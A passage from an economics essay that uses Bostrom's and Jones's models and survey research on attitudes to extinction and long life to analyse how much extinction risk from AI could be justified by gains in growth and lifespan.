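The time trade-off involves no risk. The patient chooses between, say, ten years with the illness and a smaller number of healthy years. The patient in the example would need eight healthy years if all years were equally valuable, but only 7.4 if k = 0.26, because the years given up come at the end and are worth less. A gap between the two answers is therefore a sign of curvature.

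Researchers can also measure k by asking people how many guaranteed years of life would be as good as an even chance of living 80 more years or dying immediately. The answer should be 40 years if k is 0, 31 if k is 0.26 and 20 if k is 0.5.

Bostrom reports that estimates of k typically fall between 0.15 and 0.35, and he uses 0.26 as a middle value. Doubling a person's remaining years justifies a risk of 45% if k is 0.15 and 36% if k is 0.35. The justified risk would fall to 4.9%, the figure for 10% growth in Jones's model, only if k were about 0.93.

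These estimates may partly reflect impatience, because extra years always come at the end of life. Even with no curvature, discounting at 1% a year lowers the cutoff for a doubling from 50% to 40%. Bostrom applies his curvature to years he has already discounted at 3%, so he may be counting some impatience twice. Answers to gambles are also hard to interpret, since people often give small probabilities too much weight. Nobody has lived 200 years, so any k for such lives is an extrapolation.

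In Bostrom's model, with a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after a successful launch, the curvature lowers the highest acceptable risk from 72% to 61% if the only alternative is never to launch. It also lengthens the best delay. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is 6.7 years without curvature, which leaves a 25% risk at launch, and about 8.5 years with it, which leaves 20%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay rises from zero to about a year.

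Applying the same curvature to the discounted totals in Jones's model, with γ = 2, lowers the cutoff from 29% to 22% for 10% growth with a halved death rate, and from 4.9% to 3.6% for growth alone. Growth with longer lives still justifies about six times as much risk as growth alone.

### If the value of extra years had a ceiling

A power function with k below 1 has no upper limit, so a long enough life could justify any risk short of certain death. Bostrom also tries a function that levels off:

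value of T years = (1 − e^(−κT))/κ.

However long a life lasts, its value never exceeds 1/κ. The largest risk that even an endless life could justify is

δ* = e^(−κT₀),

which is also the value of the next year after T₀, compared with the first. The table shows the results for someone with 40 years left.

| κ | Highest possible value, in first years | Cutoff for 80 years | Cutoff for an endless life |
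|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 250 | 46% | 85% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 31% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 12% | 14% |

With κ = 0.05, even an endless life justifies a risk of only 14%, the same as an immediate jump to unlimited consumption when γ is 2 and incomes would not otherwise grow. Jones's claim that longer lives escape diminishing returns is therefore an assumption about how people value years. But for the limit to be this strict, the forty-first year would have to be worth less than a seventh of the first. Bostrom chose a κ of 0.004 to match the measured curvature, and at that value the limit hardly affects the benefit of doubling the length of life.

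The "full cup" view, which Bostrom discusses and rejects, holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living much longer is not significantly better. This view sets a much lower limit on acceptable risk. If years after 70 counted for nothing, preventing every earlier death would justify a risk of only about 5% for a newborn, because most Americans already reach that age. Doubling lifespans from there would justify no further risk.

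Bostrom argues that people find this view plausible because they associate old age with illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which successful AI might remove. He cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their relatives and other representatives underestimated how reluctant they were, and patients who were still alive a year later would give up even less. The study is good evidence that people over 80 can value their remaining years highly, but it doesn't show how much a 40-year-old would risk to reach 150.

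In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults said they would not want a treatment that slowed ageing and let people live to at least 120, while 38% said they would. About two thirds expected most other people to want it. The median ideal lifespan was 90. If people gained nothing from living past their ideal, raising life expectancy from today's American average of 79 to 90 would justify an extinction risk of 12%. But respondents may have imagined decades of frailty, and people who turn down the treatment in middle age may feel differently at 85.

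### When everyone faces the same risk

Jones's planner also sees no difference between the certain death of 10% of people and a 10% chance that everyone dies, although Jones concedes that "many people have the instinct that these two risks should not be symmetric".

We can estimate how far this instinct would lower the cutoffs by adding an extra loss, E, to extinction. The planner then accepts a risk of up to

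δ* = (U_AI − U₀) / (U_AI + E).

Suppose E equals the value of the future without AI, so that extinction is twice as bad as losing that future alone. With γ = 2, the cutoff falls from 29% to 17% for growth and a halved death rate, and from 4.9% to 2.5% for growth alone. Aversion to extinction therefore makes any risk of it less acceptable, but longevity remains a better reason than growth to accept that risk.

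Evolution may help explain such an aversion. Suppose that individuals in two populations each leave either one or two offspring, with equal probability. In the first population, the outcomes are independent, so the population grows by half every generation. In the second, everyone has two offspring in a good generation and one in a bad generation. This population typically grows by only 41% a generation, because a bad generation reduces everyone's offspring at once. After 20 generations, the first population has grown about 3,300-fold and the second about 1,000-fold, even though every individual faced the same odds. Natural selection should therefore favour individuals who avoid shared risks.

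Extinction is the extreme case of a shared risk. A population that would otherwise grow by 20% a generation still grows by 8% if a tenth of its members die each generation. If there is instead a 10% chance each generation that everyone dies, the average population across all possible outcomes is the same, but the chance that anyone is alive after 50 generations is only 0.5%. Jones's planner considers only the average, so it treats the two risks as equal.

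In a 2010 survey of how preferences evolved, the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson used a similar example to argue that shared risk also makes people more impatient, as Collins describes in *Impatience and aggregate risk*. Their 2019 paper, *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, shows that the effect of shared risk depends on its type and on people's ages. Under some conditions, shared risk to fertility at young ages speeds up population growth, while the same risk at old ages slows it. Even where the argument holds, it explains why people might fear shared risks more but doesn't give a planner a reason to do so.

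A dislike of shared risk may also explain some of the disagreement about γ. Robson and Orr (2021), in *Evolved attitudes to risk and the demand for equity*, suggest that people put less money into shares than their attitudes to other risks would predict because a falling stock market hurts many people at once. If so, the high values of γ that economists infer from investors partly reflect this dislike. Those values might then be a better guide to decisions about AI than the lower values inferred from working hours, and growth would justify less risk.

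### The Paradox of Doom

Extinction also differs from ordinary death for anyone who cares about their descendants. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares a yearly individual death risk, m, with a yearly extinction risk, M. A purely selfish person discounts next year's welfare by the factor (1 − m)(1 − M), in which the two risks are interchangeable. Someone who values their whole family line, or dynasty, multiplies this by (1 + b), where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, only 1 − M remains, because new family members make up for individual deaths but cannot make up for extinction.

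They also consider a "selfish gene" perspective, in which a child counts for about half as much as the person who died. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so births make up for only part of the loss.

This limits Jones's argument that lower death rates and extinction risk are "in the same units". In the earlier example, AI cuts the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% but brings a yearly extinction risk of 0.5%. The next table uses this example, adds 1% a year for impatience, and assumes that births always match deaths and consumption stays the same.

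| What the person values | Discount rate without AI | Discount rate with AI | Change in the value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own life | 2% | 2% | None |
| Their genes | 1.5% | 1.75% | −14% |
| Their dynasty | 1% | 1.5% | −33% |

The exchange leaves the selfish person no better or worse off, but it destroys a third of the future's value for someone who cares only about the size and welfare of their dynasty. Most parents are probably somewhere in between, since they care about their descendants but don't see a new baby as a replacement for a relative who has died.

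The paradox in the title is that recognising a danger of extinction makes people more impatient, so they have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. With a stable population and no other discounting, a dynasty's future is worth 1/M years of welfare, where M is the yearly risk of extinction. Cutting that risk from 1% to 0.5% adds 100 years of welfare, but cutting it from 2% to 1.5% adds only 17.

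Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for measures that people believe will succeed in lowering the risk. This matters because the paradox reverses if a measure removes nearly all of the danger. Cutting the yearly risk from 2% to 0.1% adds 950 years' worth, compared with 900 for cutting it from 1% to 0.1%. A higher starting risk therefore strengthens the case for a near-complete solution, even though it weakens the case for small improvements in safety.

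### How bad people think extinction would be

Research on smaller disasters gives little support to the instinct Jones mentions. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) review studies of how people judge risks to society and find more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Catastrophe aversion here means preferring possible losses that vary less when the average loss is the same.

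Fairness may be one reason. If one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, they never both die. If each independently faces a 50% risk, the odds are fair, but there is a 25% chance that both die. Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that equalising independent risks always conflicts in this way with avoiding catastrophes. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that his result has limited relevance to real catastrophes, in which people's risks are linked. In an extinction, everyone faces the same risk and shares the same fate, which some people might find fairer than letting a tenth of humanity die.

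Unlike extinction, smaller disasters leave survivors who can rebuild. To find out how much this matters to people, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked them to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked these participants which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. They classed anyone who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

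The experiments included 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. Some participants saw a different version of the question.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophe makes people infertile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | – |
| Victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
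| Survivors go on to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long-term future unless something draws their attention to it. Answers differed greatly between versions of the question, which suggests that many people have no settled view.

The low figures in the first row don't show that most people agree with Jones's planner. Judged by deaths alone, the first difference is four times the second. Someone would judge the second difference greater only if they considered the end of humanity, apart from the deaths themselves, worse than losing 60% of everyone alive. A person who considered it as bad as losing half of everyone alive would still not count as finding extinction uniquely bad. In Jones's model, counting only people alive today, an extra loss of 60% would lower the cutoff from 29% to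 about 20% in the case with growth and a halved death rate.

The last row is closest to what optimists expect from AI, but it can support either caution or using AI. If a wonderful future is possible only with AI, we would lose it by going extinct or by never using AI.

A later paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. About two thirds of the participants asked said that extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, and about 7% of the Americans said it would be good. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants.

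When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. The median participant wanted to spend 11% of the world's income on reducing it. But when another group ranked extinction risk against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority, Americans gave a median answer of 30% and Chinese participants 40%.

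The 30% threshold doesn't mean that people would accept a 30% risk of extinction in return for benefits from AI. Someone can think that health care deserves more attention than a 10% risk of extinction and still object to a company creating that risk. The thresholds are also unstable. In a further experiment with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first considered a threat to a city of one million people. This lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't change how they ranked extinction against other problems. People evidently don't set priorities as the planner does, by multiplying probabilities by losses.

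### What surveys about AI ask

Surveys about AI mostly ask how likely extinction is. No published survey appears to have asked what risk people would accept in exchange for a stated gain in income or lifespan. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. On one question, about the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, answered by the audience at a Harvard event before it began, but people who attend such events are probably more worried than most.

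Questions about the speed of AI development come closer to asking what people would accept. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) let people choose between accelerating AI progress, keeping its present pace, slowing it and pausing it indefinitely. But it didn't specify the benefits or risks of each choice. Someone might choose a slower pace because they think the danger is high, because they expect few benefits, or because they would refuse even a small risk for a large benefit. Häggström's guess that most people would reject a 1% risk of catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000 therefore remains untested.
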